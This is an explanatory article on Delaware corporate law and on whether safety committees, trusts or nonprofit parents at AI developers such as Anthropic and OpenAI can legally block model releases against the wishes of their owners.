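# Can a Safety Board Veto the Owners of an AI Company?

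## What makes a safety veto binding on a company's owners?

Several companies that build advanced AI systems have a committee, board, trust or nonprofit whose task includes stopping unsafe decisions, such as releasing a model that would help its users break into computer networks. This safety body matters most when the people who own or control the company want to go ahead anyway. Its veto binds them only if it has the legal power to block the decision and they cannot lawfully override or abolish that power on their own. The second condition is much harder to meet, because a company's board can create a blocking power with a single vote and can often revoke it the same way.

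People disagree about whether such a veto is a good idea. Owners collect the profit from a release, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who hold no shares, so owners may trade safety for profit. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns in its prospectus that its public mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value. But a safety body that nobody can remove may block safe and useful products, protect its members' own positions or judge badly, and nobody could then correct it. In *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, Whitehead objected to individual judgment as the final line of defence. Whitehead had founders chiefly in mind, but much the same objection applies to a committee that picks its own successors.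 Every design faces this tension, because any rule that stops owners from removing a good safety body also protects a bad one.

### How stockholders, directors and managers share control

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's statute supplies most of the basic rules. Stockholders own the shares, but the authority to manage the business belongs exclusively to the board of directors, according to Open Casebook, an online casebook for law students. Stockholders elect the board and vote on whether to approve fundamental changes such as mergers, as Open Casebook's *Shareholder Voting* explains, and by default each share carries one vote.

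Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, stockholders normally elect directors every year, and the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority. Someone with more than half of the votes can therefore fill every seat up for election, unless the company's charter, its founding document, allows cumulative voting, which lets smaller holders put all their votes toward one candidate.

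The law does not require a stockholder vote on releasing an AI model. An owner who wants a model released cannot order the release, and has to persuade or replace the board.

Directors in turn hire and fire the executives and oversee long-term strategy, and courts seldom second-guess them. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that under the business judgment rule, a decision stands if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and acted in good faith and with due care, even if the decision later proves unwise. A board that properly considers a safety warning and releases the model anyway would usually have little to fear from a stockholder's lawsuit.

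The board can also delegate part of its work to a committee. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter lets a committee exercise the board's full authority over the business, to the extent the board or the bylaws provide, so a safety committee can have complete control over releases. However, every member must be a director, and outside scientists would have to join the board to serve. The committee also cannot adopt, amend or repeal a bylaw, so it cannot protect itself by writing its role into the bylaws.

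### Votes without money

An ordinary share carries both a claim on the company's profits and a vote, but a company can separate the two. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter permits classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers, and the charter may also give one class the right to elect particular directors.

AI developers have used this freedom in different ways. At SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, insiders hold shares with ten times the votes of ordinary ones, according to Whitehead. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns about 26% of the operating company but can appoint and remove its directors. At Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, a company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the general votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That share carries no claim on profits, and a separate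 trust elects most of the board.

"The owners" is therefore a loose phrase. The people with the most money at stake may have few votes, and the people with the votes may have no say over most of the board seats. Delaware law has a more useful term, the controlling stockholder. For its rules on conflicts of interest, the Delaware Code applies the term to anyone who

- holds a majority of the votes in the election of directors, or of the directors who together command a majority on the board;
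- has a right, by contract or otherwise, to choose a majority of the board; or
- holds at least a third of the votes and has enough managerial authority to wield the same power as a majority holder.

The definition counts votes and board seats, not money, so as worded, a trust with no financial interest in a company could be a controlling stockholder. Stock exchanges apply a similar idea. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* noted that Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's requirements because of the trust's power over the board, not the founders' 50.1% of voting rights.

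### Where a company can write a safety rule

The same sentence, "no release without the committee's consent", has a different strength depending on the document that contains it.

A company comes into existence by filing its charter, formally called the certificate of incorporation, with the state. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 102* describes the charter as the basic governing document, which can limit what the board may do. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter normally requires both a board resolution and a stockholder vote to change it. Sometimes a class vote is also required, in which the holders of one class of shares can block a change that everyone else supports.

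Bylaws are the company's internal rules on matters such as meetings, officers and committees, and they may not contradict the charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, the stockholders can amend the bylaws, and the charter may give the directors the same power, but doing so does not take it away from the stockholders.

A board resolution is a decision the directors adopt by vote, and a later board can usually reverse it by another vote. A contract is an enforceable promise to another party, such as an investor or a trust. A new board inherits the company's contracts, although the parties can agree to change them, and the company could break one and face the consequences.

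Some AI developers are public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. In August 2026, Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reported a decision of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, that gives this duty some practical effect. Directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation generally have to seek the highest value reasonably available for the stockholders. The court held that PBC directors do not have to pursue that value to the exclusion of the company's public purpose and the other people it affects.

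PBC status therefore gives cautious directors legal cover but does not require directors to be cautious. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors satisfy their balancing duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgment would approve it. A board could meet that standard while releasing a model that its own safety staff opposed.

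A nonprofit parent is an organisation without stockholders that controls a for-profit company, either through shares or through the right to appoint its directors. The OpenAI Foundation is the main example. The company's investors have no votes in the nonprofit, so they cannot remove its board. The two organisations can still be less separate in practice than they are formally. Whitehead noted that the foundation's board overlaps heavily with the company's, and took this as a sign that operational power lies increasingly with the chief executive.

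### Five powers that people call a veto

Suppose a developer's testers find that a new model is good at planning cyberattacks, and the chief executive wants to release it on Monday. A safety body might hold any of five powers.

| Power | What happens at the developer | Who decides about the release |
|---|---|---|
| Giving advice | An expert panel recommends against the release | The chief executive, who may ignore the panel |
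| Asking for a delay | A committee asks for two more weeks of cyberattack tests | The chief executive, at once or after the two weeks |
| Approving or refusing a decision | The model cannot go out without a committee's consent, and the committee refuses | The committee |
| Electing directors | A trust replaces two directors who favoured the release | The board, with its new members |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board removes the chief executive for insisting on the release | The successor, under the board's direction |

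Strictly speaking, only the power to approve or refuse a decision is a veto. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has this kind of power, since it can require safety measures up to halting a release. Advice and requests for delay may work well while everyone is on good terms. A chief executive who ignores a written warning takes a personal risk if things go wrong, but one who is willing to take that risk can still go ahead.

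Appointment power, the right to elect and remove directors, is broader than a veto but less direct, though the two are easily confused. A body that can fill most of the board can change the company's whole direction, but it cannot directly stop a particular release. NDTV Profit made this distinction about Anthropic's trust, which can elect and remove most of the directors but cannot itself dismiss the chief executive under the powers in the prospectus. The new directors do not have to follow the trust's wishes, because they owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. They may look at the same test results as the trust and approve a release it would like to stop.

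Dismissal is a direct power but a blunt one. A board with no other power must either allow a questionable release or remove the head of the company over it. In borderline cases, most boards would presumably allow the release.

### Five tests for a veto

Whether a safety body could hold out against the people with the votes depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Scope: which decisions does the power cover?
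2. Notice: does the body learn of those decisions in time?
3. Membership: who appoints and removes the body's members?
4. Durability: who can amend or abolish the power?
5. Enforcement: who can make the company obey?

A veto's scope depends mostly on how it is drafted. A committee with a veto over "releases" may have no say when the company trains a larger model, lets its own staff use an unreleased one or gives a business partner early access. Some limits come from the statute, which bars a board committee from taking the board's place in approving a merger that needs a stockholder vote. The company could therefore still be sold to a buyer with other plans, even if a committee had full control over releases.

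A safety body needs a right to advance notice because some decisions cannot be reversed. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, users can remove the safeguards or train the model further for harmful purposes. The developer cannot make them install a corrected version, so a veto after publication comes too late. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can still restrict or withdraw access after a late objection, but it cannot undo harm that users have already done. The original design of Anthropic's trust gave the trustees a right to advance notice of certain key actions, according to Morley, Berger and Simmerman in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. A safety body also needs access to the test results, since a committee that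 sees only management's summary will find it hard to refuse.

By default in Delaware, holders of a majority of the votes can remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause, which leaves the members of a safety body exposed. The Delaware Code limits this power for some companies. If directors serve staggered terms, stockholders need cause to remove them unless the charter provides otherwise. If one class of shares elects a director, only holders of that class can remove that director without cause. A safety committee whose members are all elected by a separate class is therefore much better protected from an ordinary majority than one whose members are all elected by stockholders generally.

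A safety veto can look sound but fail the test of durability, because owners may be able to replace the board that created it. Suppose a company has one class of shares, no staggered terms for directors and no special provisions in its charter. Its board passes a resolution creating a three-member safety committee with the power to block any release. An investor with 60% of the votes wants to release a model, but the committee blocks it. The investor has no right to overrule the committee or order the managers to ignore it, but can remove the directors and elect new ones, who then repeal the resolution and approve the release. None of this defies the veto or breaks the law, and the shareholders with the other 40% of the votes cannot prevent it.

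Moving the committee's power from the resolution into the bylaws would not help much, because the same investor could vote to amend the bylaws. A rule in the charter can be far harder to remove if repealing it requires the consent of someone the investor does not control. Replacing a board over a safety dispute takes time and attracts publicity, which would deter some investors, but the strength of that deterrent depends on how much the investor wants the release.

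If a company disregards a valid refusal, someone needs both the legal standing to go to court and a reason to do so. Under PBC law, that group can be small. Directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of their interest in the company's stated benefit, and only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. For a listed company, the Delaware Code lowers the threshold to $2 million worth of shares if that is less, whereas 2% of a company worth $500 billion would be $10 billion of stock. But some of the investors who can sue may have wanted the release in the first place, and a person whom the model harms has no claim under this rule unless they own enough stock.

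## Can Delaware law protect a safety veto from a majority shareholder?

Delaware law can protect a safety veto from an owner with most of the votes, but only if the charter requires someone the owner does not control to agree to the veto's removal. If the veto is in any other document, the owner can remove it at will.

Suppose a developer has nine directors and needs its safety body's consent to release a new model. An investor with 60% of the votes wants to abolish this rule. The steps the investor must take depend on where the company wrote the rule. The table assumes that the charter has no protective terms beyond those in the first column.

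| Where the veto sits | The investor's steps | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| A board resolution | 1. Remove the directors and elect new ones. 2. The new board repeals the resolution. | Nobody |
| A bylaw | 1. Repeal the bylaw by stockholder vote. 2. Replace the directors if they still will not release the model. | Nobody |
| The charter, without a class vote | 1. Replace the directors. 2. The new board proposes an amendment. 3. Vote for it. 4. The company files it with the state. | Nobody |
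| A special share in the hands of an independent trust, with a class vote | 1–3. As for the charter. 4. Obtain the trust's separate vote. | The trust |

### Removing a resolution or a bylaw

Under section 228 of the Delaware Code, holders of enough votes can act by written consent, without a meeting, prior notice or a vote, unless the charter forbids it. With a single signed consent, the investor can remove all nine directors and name their successors, who can repeal the resolution and approve the release the same day.

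A company can slow an investor's takeover of its board. If its charter bars stockholders from acting by written consent, the investor needs a meeting, which requires at least ten days' notice to stockholders. Staggered terms cause a longer delay. If three of the nine seats are up for election each year, the investor wins three seats at the first annual meeting and a majority only at the second.

Careless drafting can easily eliminate that delay. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code, the bylaws set the number of directors unless the charter does. The investor could amend the bylaws to create ten more seats and let the stockholders fill them, which would produce a friendly majority of ten to nine without removing anyone. If a bylaw sets the staggered terms, the investor can repeal it. The charter has to fix both the size of the board and the staggered terms, and even then the investor only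 has to wait for two elections.

This investor can remove a bylaw more easily than a board resolution, because stockholders can repeal a bylaw over the board's objection, while undoing a resolution requires a new board. Even after the repeal, directors who agree with the safety committee can keep refusing to release the model, and the investor then has to replace them too.

Putting the veto in a bylaw also limits who can hold it. Section 141(a) puts the board in charge of the business except where the statute or the charter provides otherwise, and it makes no exception for bylaws. A bylaw can still give a committee of directors the final decision on releases, but one that gave it to outside scientists would be open to challenge.

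### What happened when boards and controllers fought

Edward Lampert controlled Sears Hometown, a retailer with a chain of small-town stores. A committee of independent directors planned to liquidate the chain, and Lampert thought the plan would destroy value. He used a written consent to remove two directors and change the bylaws so that a liquidation needed approval from 90% of the board in two votes at least 30 business days apart.

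In *In re Sears Hometown* (2024), the Court of Chancery upheld these steps. It held that a controlling stockholder who uses votes to change the status quo must not harm the company or its minority stockholders knowingly or through gross negligence. Lampert met that standard because he acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds for his view. But he could not show that his later buyout of the minority was fair, and the court awarded damages.

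The investor in the example could use the same tools, and the duty in *Sears Hometown* would be a weak obstacle. That duty protects the company and its other stockholders, who may well profit from an early release. Danger to the public matters only so far as lawsuits or a damaged reputation would hurt the company. A 2025 change to section 144 of the Delaware Code has since weakened the duty somewhat by limiting controlling stockholders' liability for damages to cases of disloyalty, bad faith, knowing illegality or an improper personal benefit. A grossly careless controller might still face an injunction but would not owe damages.

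A board might try to take away the owner's majority before the owner can act, as CBS's directors did in 2018. National Amusements, the Redstone family's company, held about 80% of the votes in CBS but only about a tenth of the economic interest. It also controlled Viacom, and CBS's independent directors feared it would force the two companies to merge. The directors planned a dividend of voting shares to all stockholders, which would have cut National Amusements' share of the votes to about 17%.

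CBS asked the Court of Chancery to stop National Amusements from replacing directors or changing the bylaws before the board could meet. The court found CBS's claim arguable but refused, because it regarded restraining a controller in advance as an extraordinary step when it could review the controller's actions afterwards. By then, National Amusements had signed a consent changing the bylaws to require the votes of 90% of the directors for such a dividend. The board approved the dividend anyway, by 11 to 3, on condition that the courts upheld it. The two sides settled that September, and the dividend never took effect.

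No court decided whether a board may dilute its controlling shareholder to protect the company, so a safety-minded board that copied CBS's attempt would be relying on an untested theory. It would also have to act before the owner blocked it, which would take only one signature.

### Moving the veto into the charter

A veto in the charter is harder to repeal than one in the bylaws, even without a class vote. Under section 242(b) of the Delaware Code, the board must adopt the text of a charter amendment and declare it advisable before the stockholders vote, so the investor cannot repeal the veto while the current directors oppose it. But the investor can replace those directors and then supply the required majority of the outstanding votes alone.

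The charter can require more than a majority vote to repeal the veto. If it requires two-thirds, the investor's 60% is not enough, and the statute prevents a simple majority from deleting the two-thirds rule first. But the investor may be able to reach two-thirds by acquiring more votes. For example, if the investor holds 60 of 100 votes and a friendly board sells it new shares carrying 20 more, it will hold 80 of 120, exactly two-thirds.

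Selling shares to the investor would be a controlling stockholder transaction, which can expose the directors and the investor to a lawsuit. Section 144 of the Delaware Code protects such a deal if a committee of disinterested directors approves it, if the disinterested stockholders approve it, or if it is fair to the company and its stockholders. An investor who pays a full price for the new shares could probably meet the fairness condition.

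The charter also offers more freedom in designing the veto. It can give part of the board's authority to people who are not directors, so outside experts could decide on releases. The Delaware Code also allows charter terms to depend on outside facts, including "a determination or action by any person or body". A charter could therefore prohibit the release of any model until a named testing laboratory has certified it, provided the charter clearly explains how certification affects the prohibition.

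Section 141(d) of Delaware's corporation statute allows the charter to give some directors more votes than others. Suppose the safety director has three votes and the other eight directors have one each. Those eight then hold 8 of the 11 votes, or about 73%. If the charter requires 75% for a release, the safety director can block it alone but cannot force any decision on the others. An ordinary majority of the board could not propose deleting the 75% rule, because the statute requires the same 75% vote to do so. The investor could still try to replace the safety director, so this design depends on who elects that person.

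### Giving the veto to an independent trust

In the strongest of the four versions, the charter creates a special share, often called a golden share, and requires its holder's consent for every release. The company issues the share to an independent trust. The share also lets the trust elect the safety director, but gives it almost no claim on profits.

The investor can still replace the other eight directors, have them propose an amendment and vote for it with 60% of the shares. But section 242(b)(2) of the Delaware Code gives each class of stock a separate vote on any amendment that would adversely change its powers, preferences or special rights. The trust is the only holder in its class, so if it votes no, the amendment fails even if every other stockholder supports it.

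A charter can weaken this protection by allowing exceptions. Anthropic's trust holds a special class of shares, but Morley and colleagues explained that, under the original design, a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's rights without the trustees' consent. The protection also does not cover rights that belong to a company's stock generally. Fox Corporation has one class of stock with votes and another with almost none. In 2022 its voting stockholders approved an amendment that shielded officers from some damages claims. Holders of the non-voting class argued that they should have had a class vote because they were losing a right to sue. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against them in 2024 because that right was not special to their class.

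This distinction matters when drafting a safety veto. If the charter states that "the holder of the special share must consent to every release", the veto is a power of the share and the trust can protect it. But if one article creates a safety committee and another gives the trust a share, a court might treat the committee as a general feature of the company. The trust would then have no automatic class vote on abolishing it. The drafter can avoid this dispute by listing in the charter every article that requires the trust's consent to change.

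The charter should authorise only as many special shares as the trust holds. If it authorises 100 and the trust holds one, a hostile board could issue the other 99 to the investor, who would then control the class vote. Increasing the number later normally requires the class's consent, and the charter should omit the usual waiver of that requirement.

### Getting around the special share

An investor who cannot amend the charter can try to get around this, most obviously through a merger. Under the Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* subchapter, a merger normally needs the approval of the board and of a majority of the outstanding voting stock, and the merger agreement can rewrite the surviving company's charter and convert shares into cash. The investor could therefore set up a shell company, merge the developer into it and pay the trust a few dollars for its special share.

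A class vote on charter amendments may not stop a majority shareholder from removing the veto through a merger, because Delaware courts treat mergers and amendments as separate procedures with their own rules. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court gave preferred stockholders a class vote on a merger that eliminated their rights, because their charter protected them against changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The Court of Chancery had refused a class vote in an earlier case where the charter lacked that wording. A safety charter therefore needs it, and preferably a separate requirement that the trust approve any merger.

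Conversion is a similar route. With a majority of the outstanding votes, a Delaware corporation can become a limited liability company or a corporation of another state, under new governing documents. If the corporation was formed before August 2022, the Delaware Code applies its charter's restrictions on mergers to conversions too. The charter of a corporation formed since then must mention conversions expressly to restrict them.

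A company can use a merger to place itself under a new holding company without a stockholder vote, unless its charter requires one. Everyone's shares become equivalent shares in the new parent. The statute gives a special share considerable protection in this kind of merger. The parent's charter must match the old one, and any action that needed the stockholders' approval before the merger now needs the same approval from the parent's stockholders. These rules preserve a veto that belongs to a stockholder, such as the trust. They don't guarantee a veto held by a committee of directors, because the committee's consent is not a stockholder vote.

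The investor could also get around the veto by moving the model out of the company. Suppose the charter prohibits "the Company" from releasing a model without the trust's consent. The board could license the model's weights to another business the investor owns, and that business could release the model without the developer itself releasing anything. Delaware requires a stockholder vote only on a sale of all or substantially all of a company's assets, and the investor would win that vote anyway. A less conspicuous approach is to train the next model in a new subsidiary whose charter contains no veto.

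The rules on controlling stockholder transactions would apply to the licence, but their test is whether the deal was fair to the company and its stockholders, so the sale of a dangerous model at a good price would pass. To prevent this, the charter has to require the trust's consent to any transfer or licence of model weights, training code or key staff, and to any release by a subsidiary or affiliate. It should also require every subsidiary to adopt the same veto in its own charter.

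Such a transfer defeated a decision by Ben & Jerry's independent board. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, the merger agreement gave that board primary responsibility for the company's social mission. In 2021 the board decided to end sales in the occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever had kept authority over finance and operations, and in 2022 it sold the Israeli business to the local licensee, who kept selling there. The board still had its powers under the agreement, but the business it wanted to restrict was no longer part of the company. A court refused the board a preliminary injunction, and the parties settled in December 2022.

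Finally, the investor can leave the veto in place but make it hard to use. The board controls the budget and can refuse to pay for the trust's staff, lawyers or computing time for tests. Refusing doesn't amend the charter, so the class vote can't block it. Anthropic's original arrangement partly addressed this by contract. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees could request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, although the company could withhold them to avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

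A guaranteed budget in the charter is one remedy, but the wording of the veto may matter more. Cutting the trust's funding helps the investor if the trust has fourteen days to object and silence counts as approval. If every release instead requires the trust's written consent, cutting its funding stops all releases, so the board has a reason to pay for the tests. The right to elect a director also helps, because section 220 of the Delaware Code lets a director inspect the company's records for a purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company refuses, it has to prove that the purpose is improper. The board would therefore find it harder to withhold test results from the trust's director than from the trust itself.

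### Using a contract with the trust

A company that does not want to amend its charter could instead promise the trust by contract not to release models without the trust's consent. Until recently, such a promise was legally doubtful. The question became urgent in a dispute involving the investment bank Moelis & Company and its founder and controlling stockholder, Ken Moelis.

Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Controversial Moelis Decision* describes a 2014 agreement in which the investment bank Moelis & Company gave its founder sweeping approval rights over most company decisions. A pension fund that owned shares sued. In February 2024, the Court of Chancery held that the main provisions were void because section 141(a) gives the board authority to manage the company, and a contract outside the charter could not take away so much of that authority.

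The legislature responded within months. A new section 122(18), in the Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter, allows a company to promise its current or prospective stockholders that it will not take specified actions without the consent of particular people or bodies. It applies despite section 141(a), and the company needs to receive in return only the minimum its board sets. The trust would need to own or be about to acquire only one share to receive such a promise.

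The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision in January 2026. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, explain that the appeal depended on whether the agreement was void or voidable. A void act can never become valid, but a voidable one can, and a court may reject a challenge to it that comes too late. The test was whether the company could lawfully have adopted the same terms by any method. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* notes that it could have done so through a charter amendment, so the agreement was at most voidable.

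The pension fund lost only because it sued almost a decade after the signing, far beyond the three-year period that the court used as a guide. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) pointed out that the court did not decide whether the founder's rights were valid. The court also did not rule on the substance of the new statute. A safety contract signed today can rely on section 122(18), but that section is largely untested, and its limits matter a lot when the owner is hostile.

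If the 60% investor replaces the board, the contract still binds the company, but the new directors could breach it. The consequences may be mild, because a trust with no financial stake would struggle to prove it lost money. The contract should therefore state that the trust can seek a court order to stop the release.

The directors could also try to change the charter. The Delaware Code makes a stockholder contract unenforceable against the company to the extent that it conflicts with the charter. Under the statute, a general clause giving the board power over releases would not create a conflict, but an amendment that expressly forbids outside consent to releases might. No class vote would block that amendment, because the trust's right comes from a contract and not from its share. The trust can reduce this risk by getting the investor to sign the contract too and promise not to vote for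 such an amendment. An investor may accept that term while still negotiating to buy shares but has little reason to once it holds 60%.

### Why public benefit status is not a veto

PBC status lets directors put safety ahead of profit but does not require them to. Since the investor chooses the directors, it could appoint a new board that balances the same interests differently and approves the release.

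The penalties are also light. Under section 365(c) of the Delaware Code, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance these interests has not by itself acted disloyally or in bad faith, unless the charter says otherwise. Since a charter can excuse directors from damages for carelessness, most such directors would owe no damages. A company that wants to strengthen its public purpose could use the exception to declare in its charter that a failure to balance is a breach of loyalty, though few directors would be eager to serve on its board.

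The investor can also end the company's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Until 2020, Delaware required a two-thirds vote to do this, so 60% of the vote would not have been enough. The legislature dropped that rule, and the ordinary procedure for charter amendments now applies. The investor can install a friendly board, have it propose deleting the public benefit provisions, and approve the change with a majority of the outstanding votes. The company can put the two-thirds rule back into its charter.

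A change of PBC status would not automatically need the trust's consent. Under the reasoning of the Fox decision, a public purpose seems to belong to the whole company, not to any one class of stock. The charter should therefore require the trust's consent to such a change. If it does not, and the company gives up its PBC status, the trust would keep its veto over releases, but the directors would lose their clearest legal basis for refusing a profitable release on their own.

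### Duties that come with a veto

Directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its stockholders, and they cannot fulfill those duties by promising to obey someone else. Even if they announce that they will always follow an outside safety panel's advice, they must still make their own decision when the panel recommends something they believe would badly damage the company.

Directors may give a safety panel's advice great weight. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on experts whom the company selected with reasonable care. A board can therefore follow a competent panel's advice every time, as long as it considers each matter before deciding.

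A charter veto avoids most of this difficulty. Directors who obey the charter are not handing over their judgment, because the charter never gave them the power to release a model without consent. A contract under section 122(18) avoids only part of the difficulty. That section overrides the board's general authority to manage the company, but it does not mention fiduciary duties. Stockholders could still argue that directors acted disloyally when they signed away a valuable decision or chose to honour the contract at great cost. The trust's own director also owes duties to the whole company, and so cannot vote no merely because the trust wants it.

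The holder of a veto can also owe fiduciary duties. In *Basho Technologies v. Georgetown Basho Investors* (2018), a venture investor used its contractual blocking rights to keep a software company from raising money elsewhere, then pushed through a financing on its own terms. The Court of Chancery held that the investor had controlled the company for that financing and owed it fiduciary duties. A safety trust that blocked every release until the company ran out of cash might once have faced a similar claim, though the trust would not have been self-dealing, as the investor in *Basho* was.

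The 2025 changes to section 144 make such a claim harder. A trust that holds one share with a release veto and elects one director out of nine does not meet the current definition of a controlling stockholder, set out in the previous section. A trust that elects most of the board does meet it, and must be loyal to the company and its other stockholders. But the definition is part of the rules on conflicts of interest, so a court might still look to older decisions in other kinds of dispute.

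The form of the veto also affects which duties the trust owes. If the charter transfers some of the board's authority to the trust, section 141(a) also transfers the corresponding duties. The trustees would have to judge each release much as directors do, although the charter can excuse them from damages for honest mistakes. A stockholder who withholds consent has more freedom. In *Sears Hometown*, the court imposed duties on a controller who used votes to change the status quo, and distinguished this from voting against a change. A trust that wants to refuse a profitable release on safety grounds is therefore in a stronger legal position if the charter gives it a stockholder's right of consent rather than some of the board's authority.

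## Can OpenAI's safety committee stop a release against investors' wishes?

On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop a release even if every investor in the company wants it. The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, where investors have no votes. The veto is much weaker against the Foundation's board. Nine of that board's eleven members also sit on the company's board, and together they could replace the committee's members or narrow its powers. OpenAI has not published the documents that define those powers and has disclosed little about how the committee uses them.

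### How the nonprofit came to hold a veto

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can match or outdo people at most work, benefits all of humanity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to expand its research and products. The subsidiary capped investors' profits and owed everything above the cap to the nonprofit, whose board had full authority over the business. The board could use that authority to stop a release, so it had little need for a separate safety veto.

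OpenAI created the SSC in May 2024 to advise the full board (OpenAI, 2024), and chief executive Sam Altman was one of its members. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later and became chair in September, when Altman and the board's chair, Bret Taylor, left the committee. Under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee would oversee model launches "along with the full board" and could delay a release over safety concerns. That wording left open whether the committee could delay a release if the rest of the board disagreed.

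OpenAI also has an internal Safety Advisory Group, which is easy to confuse with the SSC. It assesses risks and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, but it has no veto.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed separating its nonprofit from its business. The for-profit company would run its own operations, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, pressed for changes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Taylor acknowledged changing the plan in discussion with both states.

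On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, which was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation had given up general management of the business but kept a veto over safety and security.

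Not For Private Gain, a campaign by AI policy advocates, lawyers and a former OpenAI employee, had opposed the restructuring. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first proposal. The campaign considered the Foundation's approval rights over safety decisions the most important change.

### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

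The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains OpenAI's commitments in full. Delaware obtained nearly the same terms, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises. Several of them bear directly on a disputed release:

- When the company's directors decide safety and security issues, they must consider only the mission. They may not weigh stockholders' financial interests or any other interest.
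- The SSC can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.
- The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them.
- The SSC's chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. The chair can observe all meetings of that board and its committees.

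The mission-only duty is much stricter than the balancing that ordinary PBC law requires. If a director argued that delaying a model for three months over a safety issue would cost investors $5 billion, OpenAI's charter would forbid the board to consider that argument.

But the duty does not always favour caution. OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who believes this could approve a risky release on mission grounds alone.

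The Foundation's mission is also hard to separate from its financial interests. It owns stock in OpenAI, and has more to spend on charity when that stock is worth more. It also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this arrangement could bias the committee toward speed. OpenAI presents it as a strength because it ties the Foundation's resources to the company's long-term growth.

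### Which decisions the committee can stop

The agreements do not define "safety and security", so the public cannot tell exactly how far the veto reaches. The committee's authority comes from an unpublished resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted by unanimous written consent on 15 September 2024. The California Attorney General's memorandum quotes one line of the resolution, about overseeing "safety and security processes and practices" in the development and deployment of models. The memorandum also provides for a contract between the company and the Foundation that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. California is entitled to a copy of the contract, but OpenAI has not published it.

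Kolter interprets the committee's task broadly. In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), he mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons, the security of model weights and the effects of chatbots on people's mental health. He also thought the 2025 agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

It is less clear whether the committee can stop OpenAI from training or testing an unreleased model. The 2024 resolution covers development as well as deployment, which suggests that the committee can, but the strongest remedy the memorandum names is halting a release. To end a training run, the committee would have to argue that this was one of the "mitigation measures" it may require. That argument is reasonable, but the unpublished contract may settle the question either way.

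Business partners raise a similar difficulty. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Not For Private Gain pointed out that since the restructuring these rights no longer exclude AGI. The committee's contract binds OpenAI Group PBC. If the company gave Microsoft a model the committee had barred it from releasing to the public, the committee would have to show that sharing the model was itself a safety decision within its remit.

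Other decisions that affect safety may fall outside the veto. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the mission-only duty does not expressly cover lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests may conflict with its mission. A later assessment, Not For Private Gain (2026), asked OpenAI to reveal whether the committee had reviewed the company's Pentagon contract.

### What the committee learns and who helps it

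As chair, Kolter receives all the information the company regularly shares with its board, and any other safety information the board receives. Management therefore cannot brief the company's directors about a dangerous test result and leave him out. But this right does not help if management tells neither the board nor the committee.

A second contract, the Support and Services Agreement, could fill this gap. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company must give the Foundation the staff, research and access to models that it reasonably requires for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about whether a request is reasonable, such as one from the committee for 20 engineers to test a model for a month, the Foundation's board decides. Anthropic's trust had a weaker right to resources under its original design.

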